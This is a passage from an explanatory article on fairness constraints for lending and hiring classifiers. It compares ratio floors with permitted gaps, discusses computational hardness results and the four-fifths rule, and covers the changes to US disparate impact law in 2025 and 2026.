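Approving everyone classifies 520 applicants correctly. The most accurate classifier refuses only the 300 people in B with weaker records, and it classifies 550 correctly. But its TPR is 36% in B and 100% in A. To bring A down to 36%, the lender would have to refuse about 199 of A's repayers. Even if it chose whom to refuse as well as the records allow, it would make 137 more mistakes, far more than the 30 it avoided in B. Refusing only some of the 300 would also add more mistakes in A than it avoids in B, so the best classifier with exactly equal TPRs approves everyone.

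With a permitted gap of 5 points, the lender could refuse 23 of those 300 people and classify two more applicants correctly. The classifier would then be more accurate than approving everyone, but hardly by enough to be worth building.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that populations like this exist for any set of features with at least two possible values, but they don't estimate how common such populations are. The result holds only when the features don't fully determine repayment, because a perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity.

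### Finding the classifier

A good classifier with equal rates may exist and still be hard to find. Woodworth and colleagues show that the easiest approach, training without any constraint and correcting the decisions afterwards, can throw away the information the lender needs. Suppose group membership matches the true label for 95% of people, and another feature matches it for 90%, with errors unrelated to the group. The most accurate classifier uses group membership alone, so it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A correction based only on group and decision can then do no better than treating everyone alike, which is right half the time. A classifier that used only the other feature would be right 90% of the time and satisfy equalized odds exactly.

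The proposed remedy has two steps. The lender splits its data in half and uses the first half to find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose observed gaps are below a small limit. It then uses the second half to shrink the remaining gap by randomising decisions by group, as in the example above. Because the second step adjusts only a few probabilities, the guaranteed bound on the gap doesn't grow with the complexity of the model. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Keeping the gap below a given size therefore takes no more data, up to a constant factor, than detecting a gap of that size.

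Minimising the number of errors is a very difficult optimisation problem, even for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. Developers usually replace the error count with a smoother measure such as the hinge loss, which penalises each applicant's score in proportion to how far it falls on the wrong side of a margin. Without a fairness constraint, a computer can efficiently find the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss.

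Woodworth and colleagues prove that adding an equalized odds constraint can make the problem intractable again. In the worst case, finding a classifier whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of that of the best linear classifier satisfying equalized odds takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-XOR formulas, which means certifying that a large random set of parity equations is far from having a solution.

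The proof uses a population with two groups, the larger of which makes up 15/16 of the population and is easy to predict. For the other 1/16, even beating a coin toss is believed to be intractable. Without a constraint, the learner could predict poorly for the small group and still have low overall error. Equalized odds requires similar error rates in both groups, so the learner can achieve low error rates in the large group only by solving the hard problem in the small one.

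The theorem still applies when the constraint permits a gap, as long as the gap is below 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. However, the argument doesn't apply to equal opportunity, because in the same construction a learner could match the true positive rates by approving a random share of the small group, without learning anything about it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real credit data may be much easier, but well-behaved data doesn't guarantee an easy problem. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) prove that finding a nearly optimal linear classifier when the labels can be arbitrarily noisy is hard even if the features are independent and normally distributed. Their result involves no fairness constraint and assumes that Learning With Errors, a standard cryptographic problem about noisy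 equations, is hard.

They prove a similar result for auditing selection rates across every subgroup that a linear rule can define. The result doesn't affect a lender with only two groups, which can audit its decisions by counting approvals in each group.

Woodworth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by replacing equalized odds with a weaker condition on the correlations between score, group and label. For a linear score, this condition is a single linear equation, so training is tractable again, but equal correlations don't generally imply equal TPRs and FPRs. Developers can also train with equality constraints directly. Barthakur and Chamon give conditions under which this works with sampled data in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025). They also warn that relaxing an equality to a very small tolerance can make the optimisation numerically unstable.

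### Which obstacles are decisive

Whole-number counts rule out exact equality only when the decisions are deterministic and the set of people is fixed. Allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removes this obstacle for any group with at least ten qualified members. In the example by Pinzón and colleagues, no useful classifier achieves exact equality, even with randomisation. In the other cases equality is possible, but the limits of the model force the lender to use group membership, accept more mistakes or leave some decisions to chance.

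Sampling error is the obstacle every lender faces. It prevents anyone from confirming that a classifier's rates are exactly equal, even when they are. A lender could therefore never show that it had kept a promise of exact equality, though with enough data it can check whether it has stayed within a stated gap. Computational hardness is a weaker reason to relax the constraint, since the known result applies to equalized odds in the worst case, and the problem remains hard even when a gap of several percentage points is allowed.

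## Writing the relaxed condition

A lender that gives up exact equality has to specify how much inequality it will accept in a form that a training algorithm can use. It can set a minimum ratio between the groups' rates or a maximum difference between them. A classifier can meet one of these conditions and fail the other, and the ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals.

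### From two ratios to two inequalities

Let s_A and s_B be the groups' selection rates. They form two ratios, r = s_B/s_A and its inverse 1/r = s_A/s_B, which for the lender are 0.37/0.56 = 0.66 and 0.56/0.37 = 1.51. Unless the rates are equal, one ratio is below 1 and the other is above it. The smaller one is the disparate impact ratio, so the relaxed condition is

min(r, 1/r) ≥ δ

where δ is the ratio floor, a number between 0 and 1. The smaller of two numbers is at least δ only if both are. Multiplying s_B/s_A ≥ δ by s_A, and s_A/s_B ≥ δ by s_B, therefore turns the condition into two inequalities:

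δ·s_A ≤ s_B and δ·s_B ≤ s_A

With δ = 0.8, the value in the four-fifths rule, the lender fails the first inequality, since 0.448 is greater than 0.37, but meets the second, since 0.296 is less than 0.56. It could meet the first by approving 39 more people in B or by refusing 98 of the people it now approves in A.

Both inequalities are linear in the selection rates, which makes them easier to train with than the ratio. Each approval in B raises s_B − 0.8·s_A by 1/500, or 0.002, and each approval in A lowers it by 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008, however many people the lender has already approved. The effect of one approval on the ratio depends on both current rates. (Yes-or-no decisions still change in jumps, so many training methods replace the rates with smooth functions.)

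The linear form also works when a group has no approvals, where one of the ratios would divide by zero. *Fairness*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-lego, shows a score of 0 and a warning in that case. By the same rule, a classifier that refuses everyone would get the worst possible score, even though it satisfies both inequalities because 0 ≤ 0.

Taking the minimum means that nobody has to specify the disadvantaged group. Makhlouf and colleagues and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) instead use a single ratio, with the same group's rate always in the numerator. If that group is B, a classifier that approves 90% of B and 10% of A has a ratio of 9 and passes any floor. A single ratio makes sense for protecting one named group. Otherwise, the lender has to know in advance which group will have the lower approval rate, and training may change which group that is. Charpentier uses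 the minimum, as do Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the condition becomes δ·s_i ≤ s_j for every ordered pair of groups i and j. This is the same as requiring the lowest rate to be at least δ times the highest, which is the form used in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018). Comparing only groups with adjacent selection rates can miss a violation. If the lender had a third group with a selection rate of 0.46, that group would pass a floor of 0.8 against both A and B, but A and B would still fail against each other.

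Ten groups produce 90 inequalities. An equivalent form with only 20 adds a variable M, chosen during training along with the classifier, and requires δM ≤ s_i ≤ M for every group. These inequalities are still linear in M and the rates.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) also avoids comparing every pair of groups, by limiting the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. This allows a larger gap between groups than the same limit on pairs would. The lender approves 49.7% of all applicants, so A is 6.3 points above the overall rate and B is 12.7 points below it, although the groups are 19 points apart. With two groups, the larger difference from the overall rate equals the gap multiplied by the larger group's share of the applicants. With more groups, limiting each difference to ε allows two groups' rates to be as much as 2ε apart. The tolerance in the paper's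 theoretical guarantee is also wider for smaller groups.

Other papers add up the gaps. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) measures violations of equal opportunity by the sum of the TPR gaps over all pairs of groups. A limit of 0.2 on that sum allows a gap of 20 percentage points if there are only two groups. With ten groups, the largest gap it allows is about 2 points, because each of the eight groups outside the pair with the largest gap adds at least that much to the sum.

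### Approvals or refusals in the ratio

For equal opportunity, the lender replaces the selection rates with TPRs:

δ·TPR_A ≤ TPR_B and δ·TPR_B ≤ TPR_A

The lender's TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70, which gives a ratio of 0.875, above a floor of 0.8. The lender could refuse another 12 of B's repayers and still meet it.

Many papers write equal opportunity with FNRs instead, which is equivalent under exact equality but not under a ratio floor. The lender's FNRs are 0.20 and 0.30, a ratio of 0.67, which fails a floor of 0.8. To pass without changing its decisions in A, the lender would have to approve 10 more of B's repayers.

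A little algebra shows which version is stricter. For any two rates,

1 − ratio = gap / larger rate

The gap between groups is the same for TPRs and FNRs, so the ratio is lower for whichever has the smaller rates. This makes the FNR version stricter when the two TPRs average more than 0.5, as they usually do in a useful lending model. The difference becomes large as the classifier improves. TPRs of 0.99 and 0.97 have a ratio of 0.98, but their FNRs of 0.01 and 0.03 have a ratio of 0.33.

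If wrongful refusal is the harm that matters, a floor of 0.8 on the TPR ratio is lenient. It would allow the lender to approve every repayer in A and wrongly refuse one in five in B. The FNR ratio compares wrongful refusals directly, but it becomes unstable when they are rare. If the lender wrongly refuses 3 of A's 600 repayers and 2 of B's 200, the ratio is 0.5, and approving one more of B's repayers would raise it to 1.

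A limit on the gap between groups can be written with either TPRs or FNRs, because a 10-point gap in one is also a 10-point gap in the other. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) limits the gap in FNRs, the probability of wrongly refusing qualified people. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) limits the same gap between every pair of groups.

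Some papers mix the ratio and difference forms. Jones and colleagues score disparate impact by the smaller ratio of selection rates but equal opportunity by 1 minus the gap in TPRs. The lender gets 0.66 and 0.90 on these measures, while scikit-lego's equal opportunity score, which is a ratio, would be 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 would also be much weaker for Jones and colleagues' equal opportunity score than for a ratio. TPRs of 0.30 and 0.10 would meet it exactly, although repayers in one group would be three times as likely to get a loan as those in the other.

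### Bounds on the rates themselves

Some definitions set a minimum for each group's rate without comparing the groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this a "minimum rate constraint" and applies it to selection rates, precision (the share of approved people who are qualified) or recall (another name for the TPR). *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) formalizes the condition as every group's selection rate or TPR being above a threshold t. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) implements such constraints. One example requires a recall of at least 0.7 in every group on Fitzpatrick-17k, a dataset of skin condition images.

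For TPRs, the condition is

min(TPR_A, TPR_B) ≥ δ

Requiring every group's TPR to be at least δ is stronger than requiring the ratio of the smaller TPR to the larger to be at least δ. If the smaller TPR is at least δ, the ratio is too, because the larger TPR cannot exceed 1. The gap is then at most 1 − δ. The reverse doesn't hold, since TPRs of 0.10 in both groups have a ratio of 1. The example lender passes a ratio floor of 0.8 but fails a minimum rate of 0.8, because it approves only 70% of B's repayers.

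The same implication holds for selection rates but is less useful. A minimum selection rate of 0.8 would require the lender to approve at least 80% of each group, though only 60% of A and 40% of B would repay. A more realistic minimum of 0.3 guarantees only a ratio of at least 0.3. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) calls a preset minimum selection rate "minimum coverage". It also describes "no lost benefits", which requires a new classifier to approve each group at least as often as the old one did. For the lender, that would mean approving at least 56% of A and 37% of B. The ratio could still fall to 0.37 if the new classifier approved everyone in A and only 37% of B.

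Minimum rates are meant to prevent levelling down, in which a classifier becomes more equal by treating the better-off group worse. The lender could achieve equal opportunity by refusing 60 more of A's repayers without approving anyone else in B. Under a minimum rate of 0.8, those refusals would not help it meet the condition. *OxonFair* warns that a group's recall can still fall if this improves accuracy and the recall stays above the minimum. With a minimum of 0.7, the lender could make the same 60 refusals without violating the condition.

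Translating a minimum TPR into error rates requires care. The group with the lowest TPR has the highest FNR, so the equivalent condition is

max(FNR_A, FNR_B) ≤ 1 − δ

A definition that keeps the minimum, such as min(FNR_A, FNR_B) ≤ 0.05, limits errors only in the group with the lower FNR. A lender that wrongly refuses 2% of repayers in one group and 40% in the other satisfies it, although the gap is 38 percentage points and the ratio is 0.05.

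*Fairness Transferability* uses a lower and an upper bound on each group's TPR to limit how far apart the groups' TPRs can be when the population changes. If both TPRs lie between 0.65 and 0.85, for instance, the gap is at most 20 percentage points and the ratio of the lower to the higher is at least 0.76.

### Ratio floors against permitted gaps

Rates of 2% and 1% are one point apart and have a ratio of 0.5. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart and have a ratio of 0.83. The first pair meets a 5-point limit on the gap but not a minimum ratio of 0.8, while the second pair meets the minimum ratio but not the gap limit.

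A floor of δ on the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger permits a gap of up to (1 − δ) times the larger rate, because 1 − ratio equals the gap divided by the larger rate. The permitted gap therefore shrinks as the larger rate falls. With δ = 0.8, it is 18 points when the larger rate is 90%, but only 0.4 points when that rate is 2%.

A ratio floor of δ always guarantees a gap of at most 1 − δ. A permitted gap guarantees a ratio only if there is also a lower limit on the rates. If neither rate is below a, a gap of at most ε ensures that

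ratio ≥ a / (a + ε)

To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, the permitted gap must therefore be no more than a quarter of the lowest possible rate. That is 10 percentage points if every rate is at least 40%, but only one point if rates can be as low as 4%.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, studied how much the choice between differences and ratios matters in practice. They asked five research teams that had used one or the other in training why they had chosen it. All five had used differences simply because earlier papers did.

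The researchers ran experiments on two datasets. In COMPAS, the groups were African-American and Caucasian defendants. In LIAR, which contains statements labelled as lies or not, the groups were Democrats and Republicans. For each dataset, they drew random parameters for 1.5 million logistic regression models and measured the gap and the ratio between the groups for false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. The models' accuracies fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap in accuracy largely determined the ratio. The error rates ranged from 0 to 1, so the same gap could correspond to very different ratios.

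When Yeh and colleagues removed the sensitive attribute and its proxies from the inputs, the gaps in error rates between groups became much smaller, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could therefore meet a limit on the gap without any fairness training and still make errors several times as often in one group as in another. However, these were random models, and a developer would discard most of them for poor accuracy.

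The researchers also trained models with each approach, first by adding a penalty to the training loss based on either the gap or 1 minus the ratio. They tried 100 penalty weights with 100 random starts each. Both penalties produced nearly the same combinations of gap and ratio. This is plausible because the ratio penalty is the gap penalty divided by the larger rate, so it acts much like a gap penalty with a different weight.

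Yeh and colleagues then used a Seldonian algorithm, which is designed to guarantee with high confidence that the trained model meets its constraint. They tried six tolerances from 0.025 to 0.2, with 1,000 runs for each setting. For false negative rates on COMPAS, the models trained with a maximum difference had widely varying ratios, while those trained with a minimum ratio stayed close to a line. They recommend the ratio unless an application gives a reason to prefer the difference, such as a law that specifies a difference or a constraint that is easier to optimise.

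Part of this result follows from the setup. A tolerance of 0.1 means a gap of at most 10 points in one approach and a ratio of at least 0.9 in the other, and the ratio condition is stricter whenever the larger rate is below 1. A fairer comparison would match the two approaches on accuracy. (The paper also says that a classifier within a given ratio tolerance satisfies any smaller tolerance on the gap, but its theorem supports this only for tolerances that are equal or larger.)

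The recommendation also depends on measuring equal opportunity with false negative rates. False negative rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.5, but the same classifier's true positive rates, 98% and 99%, have a ratio of 0.99. A minimum ratio for true positive rates would miss the disparity that Yeh and colleagues want it to catch. Their argument is convincing for rare errors, as long as the ratio compares error rates.

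Reporting both measures, as they suggest for models trained on differences, takes no extra work and avoids ambiguity. For example, Yang and colleagues found an 11.35-point gap in false negative rates between men and women for SAPS II, a score that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. Their table of results gives the gap without the two rates, so the score could be missing 61% of one sex's high-risk patients and 50% of the other's, or 13% and 2%.

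Charpentier describes another option, proposed by Žliobaitė, that divides the gap in selection rates by the largest gap possible with the same number of approvals. The lender approves 745 people. If all of them came from A, the selection rates would be 74.5% and zero, so the normalised gap is 0.19/0.745, or about 0.26. A value of 1 means the groups are as unequal as the number of approvals allows.

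### Translating published notation

Papers use δ for both a maximum gap and a minimum ratio. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) calls a classifier "δ-fair" for equal opportunity if the gap in TPRs is at most δ, so a smaller δ is stricter. When δ is a minimum ratio, a larger δ is stricter. If a developer copied δ = 0.05 from that paper into software that expected a minimum ratio, one group's rate could be a twentieth of the other's. Entering a minimum ratio of 0.8 as a maximum gap would allow TPRs of 0.9 and 0.1.

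In Yang and colleagues' method, δ is the largest gap between any two groups. The training algorithm optimizes δ along with the classifier, with a penalty proportional to δ. The developer sets the weight of that penalty rather than δ directly, so the final gap is known only after training.

Authors use the same name for different forms of a criterion, and they use ε for different quantities. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) measures disparate impact by the difference in selection rates. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) uses a ratio and gives 0.2 as the usual value of the slack, ε, which corresponds to a minimum ratio of 0.8. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) uses ε for the permitted gap between error rates.

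*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses r, which stands for a ratio above, for the permitted gap in equalized odds. In the paper's example, the best classifier has to randomise some decisions under exact equality, but not with r = 0.05.

The table expresses these conditions as a minimum ratio δ or a maximum gap ε. When a paper uses either letter differently, "its δ" or "its ε" refers to that paper's own symbol.

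| Source | Condition in the source | Translation | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charpentier | disparate impact if the smaller ratio is below d | δ = d | d = 1 |
| *Classification with Fairness Constraints* | lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate | δ = τ | τ = 1 |
| *Algorithmic Fairness* | one ratio ≥ τ | δ = τ, in one direction only | no value ensures it |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | one ratio ≥ 1 − ε | δ = 1 − its ε, in one direction only | no value ensures it |
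| *The Fairness Field Guide* | ratio with slack ε | δ = 1 − its ε | ε = 0 |
| Yeh and colleagues | smaller ratio ≥ 1 − ε_r | δ = 1 − ε_r | ε_r = 0 |
| Jones and colleagues, equal opportunity | score = 1 − gap in TPRs | ε = 1 − lowest permitted score | score = 1 |
| *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* | gap in TPRs ≤ δ | ε = its δ | δ = 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | gap for every pair of groups ≤ δ | ε = its δ | δ = 0 |
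| *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* | gap in FNRs ≤ ε | the same ε | ε = 0 |
| *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* | gap in error rates ≤ ε | the same ε | ε = 0 |
| *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* | gaps in TPRs and false positive rates ≤ r | ε = r | r = 0 |

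## Setting the tolerance: the four-fifths rule and its legal standing

Relaxed constraints on selection rates usually set δ to 0.8. That value comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers that treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Officials wrote the rule to help decide which employers to look at more closely, and it has never been the legal definition of discrimination. The federal government now plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain it, although the statute behind them hasn't changed.

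### Where 0.8 comes from

Watkins and colleagues trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% threshold, only an anecdotal account of a meeting where some of the guidance's drafters wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they settled on 80%. The drafters also wanted a test of statistical significance, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one. The ratio therefore became a first filter, and the statistical test was needed only when an employer failed it.

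A 1974 memo from the federal office that oversaw government contractors used the same ratio as a trigger for further scrutiny. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out the rule in its present form. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. Its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to prioritize the cases with the most money at stake. In their questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies state that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

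The example lender's ratio of 0.66 would have been low enough to draw an investigation if its 1,500 applicants had been applying for jobs. The rule has no official role in lending, and Watkins and colleagues note that the federal fair-lending regulations don't mention it. The rule also compares only selection rates, so a developer who sets δ = 0.8 for true positive rates is using a threshold that no agency set for that purpose.

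### What the ratio does in a legal case

In 1991 Congress added a three-step test for disparate impact liability to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would reduce the disparity.

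The ratio matters only at the first step, and even there it is weak evidence. Watkins and colleagues report that courts give more weight to significance tests. The parties can also disagree about whom to count. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, a court might compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and the two could give different answers.

A ratio measures how large a disparity is, while a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. Suppose again that the lender's applicants were seeking jobs, and that the employer selected 224 people from B instead of 185. The ratio would be exactly 0.8, but the remaining gap of 11 points would be about four times its standard error. Gaps of more than two standard errors are conventionally considered significant, and the employer would need a ratio of about 0.9 to get below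 that threshold. A small employer, however, can fall below four-fifths without a significant gap. If it hires 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

Passing the four-fifths rule is not a defence in itself. Watkins and colleagues cite a federal court decision that technically satisfying the rule didn't defeat a claim, because other statistical tests were enough for the first step. Failing the rule doesn't settle a case either, since the employer can still justify the practice.

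A developer who trains the same model at several values of δ gets a list of alternatives, each with a known accuracy and disparity. If one of them is as accurate as the model in use and has a smaller disparity, it is close to what the plaintiff has to find in the third step.

### How fairness software adopted the number

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists mistook the four-fifths rule, a screening device, for the whole of disparate impact law. Feldman and colleagues had named their ratio "disparate impact", a term lawyers use for the doctrine, a court's finding and the analysis that leads to that finding. Software toolkits then spread the name and the threshold to people who had no reason to know that the ratio differed from the legal concept.

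Their survey, with figures from February 2022, covers seven toolkits and commercial products, and six of them suggest an 80% threshold. The documentation of Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring company pymetrics, calls 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it isn't. Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, passes any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and applies that range to false positive rates as well as selection rates. Two of the commercial products serve finance, where the rule has no official role. (The paper's own formula for the two-sided range misprints the upper limit as 1/(1 − τ), which would be 5 when τ = 0.8. The correct limit is 1/τ, or 1.25.)

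The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which uses the term "selection rate ratio" for the measure and has no recommended threshold. One data scientist who found no number in Fairlearn looked in IBM's toolkit and used 80%.

The paper cites more than 600,000 total downloads as a sign of how far the confusion may have spread. This overstates the problem somewhat, since Fairlearn accounts for well over half of them. Download counts also don't measure how many people relied on the threshold for legal purposes. But the basic criticism is right, because a report that a model "passes disparate impact" at 0.8 sounds like a legal conclusion. Someone who trains a model to reach exactly 0.8 has met a screening threshold without doing any of the legal analysis that would follow.

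### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order told federal agencies to stop enforcing such liability. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money.

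The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further on June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion would change each step of the test:

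- The person suing would need strong proof that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related from the start.
- An alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well, taking its cost into account.

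The opinion's specific objections to the Guidelines concern the studies that employers must conduct to validate a selection procedure. It counts 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the kind of study, and argues that the statute contains no such requirements.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on July 1 in a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never covered only intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal protections that make employers check automated decision systems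 for unjustified barriers.

The former officials have the stronger case under existing law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 decision that established the doctrine, the Supreme Court allowed liability even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress later required employers to prove business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that most requirements are job-related. How the present Supreme Court would rule is less clear. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in 2026, the Court held that a part of the Voting Rights Act banning discriminatory results applies only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel models its reading of Title VII on that decision, and Crowell & Moring expect employers to make the same arguments in court.

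Two agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The rule took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulation*, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines altogether. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts and January 2027 for it to take effect, and warns that such dates often slip.

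The EEOC can withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines without asking for public comment because they were never binding rules. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that Title VII lets the agency make binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The EEOC must take public comments before rescinding the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements, so it plans a separate rule for them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to withdraw the Guidelines has since gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by December 5, 2026, so the four-fifths rule was apparently still in the EEOC's regulations on that date. The EEOC says other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines even after a final rule.

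The consumer finance regulator has already removed the disparate impact doctrine from its equal-credit regulation, in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Borrowers could still argue that the credit statute itself allows disparate impact claims, but the regulation no longer supports them. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that act in 2015.

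### What still applies to employers

None of these steps amends Title VII. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts, and workers and applicants can still sue. National Law Review points out that withdrawing the Guidelines could make it harder for employers to defend their tests. The Guidelines described how employers could prove a test is job-related, and courts had long accepted that method. Without them, the employer still carries the burden of proof but has no official instructions for meeting it. The article advises employers to keep their validation records, since courts may go on applying the same principles.

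State and local laws have their own disparate impact standards, and some are getting stricter. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. It requires an independent audit, no more than a year old, of automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.66 must disclose it but may keep using the tool under this law.

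### The risk of using group membership

Training a classifier to narrow a disparity creates its own legal risk, because the developer uses race or sex to do it. Title VII bans intentional discrimination against anyone, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that majority-group plaintiffs face no higher burden than other plaintiffs.

Separate cut-offs are the method most open to legal challenge. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer that approved applicants from group A above 0.60 and from group B above 0.50 would be doing almost exactly what the Act prohibits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such specific provision, but it bans discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, and an applicant from A refused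 with a score of 0.55 would have an obvious complaint.

The legal status of a classifier that uses group membership only during training is less clear. Once trained, it applies the same rule to everyone and does not take race as an input. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change racial balance. A selection-rate constraint seems to fit that description, because the developer chooses the model's weights partly for their effect on each group's approval rate.

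The Office relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. New Haven's fire department had given a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact claim. The Court ruled against the department because an employer can take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and the department had none.

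But the firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken the exam when the city threw out the results. The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a classifier is more like designing an exam than throwing out the results, since the classifier hasn't yet been used to make decisions about anyone. On this reading, a constraint imposed during training is legally safer than a correction applied to the scores of actual applicants.

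The Office's own opinion supports both sides here. It still accepts liability for an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An employer that picks the model with the smaller gap from two equally accurate ones is therefore complying with the third step, but it is also choosing that model for its effect on racial balance. If choosing for that reason is unlawful too, the employer has no lawful option, so the two rules cannot both hold. The safest case is probably a model that loses no accuracy. A constraint that makes the employer pass over better-qualified people in A is much closer to what the Office condemns. Equal opportunity may also be easier to defend than demographic parity, because it targets errors about qualified people and does not fix the groups' shares of approvals, but this is not settled law.

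On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers who followed the guidelines could previously plead good-faith reliance as a defense, but they can't do so for anything they do after the rescission (DirectEmployers, 2026). Two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, *Weber* and *Johnson*, still stand (Husch Blackwell).

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral criteria with a racial purpose. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to the school district's new admissions criteria for selective magnet programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. The criteria don't mention race, but the challengers argue that the district adopted them to reduce the share of Asian American pupils, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That guarantee binds public bodies, so a ruling wouldn't directly decide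 what a private lender or employer may do under a statute. But if neutral criteria become unlawful because officials chose them for their effect on racial balance, the same reasoning could apply to a training constraint on selection rates.

### Choosing δ on other grounds

Since the law supplies no number that a developer can copy, the developer needs a reason for the one it picks. It can start by counting the people a given tolerance would affect. The lender approves 80% of A's repayers. A floor of 0.8 on the ratio of true positive rates would let it approve only 64% of B's, so 32 of B's 200 repayers would lose loans they would have got at A's rate. If the lender thinks it can justify at most 5 such refusals, the permitted gap is 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.97. For a national lender with 20,000 repayers in B, a floor of 0.8 would allow 3,200 such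 refusals.

For selection rates, the lender also has to decide how much of the difference in base rates to offset, since even a perfect classifier would fail any floor above 0.67. Lending history and social policy may give it good reasons to set such a floor, but the four-fifths figure isn't a reason in itself, because it came from a 1972 compromise over job tests.

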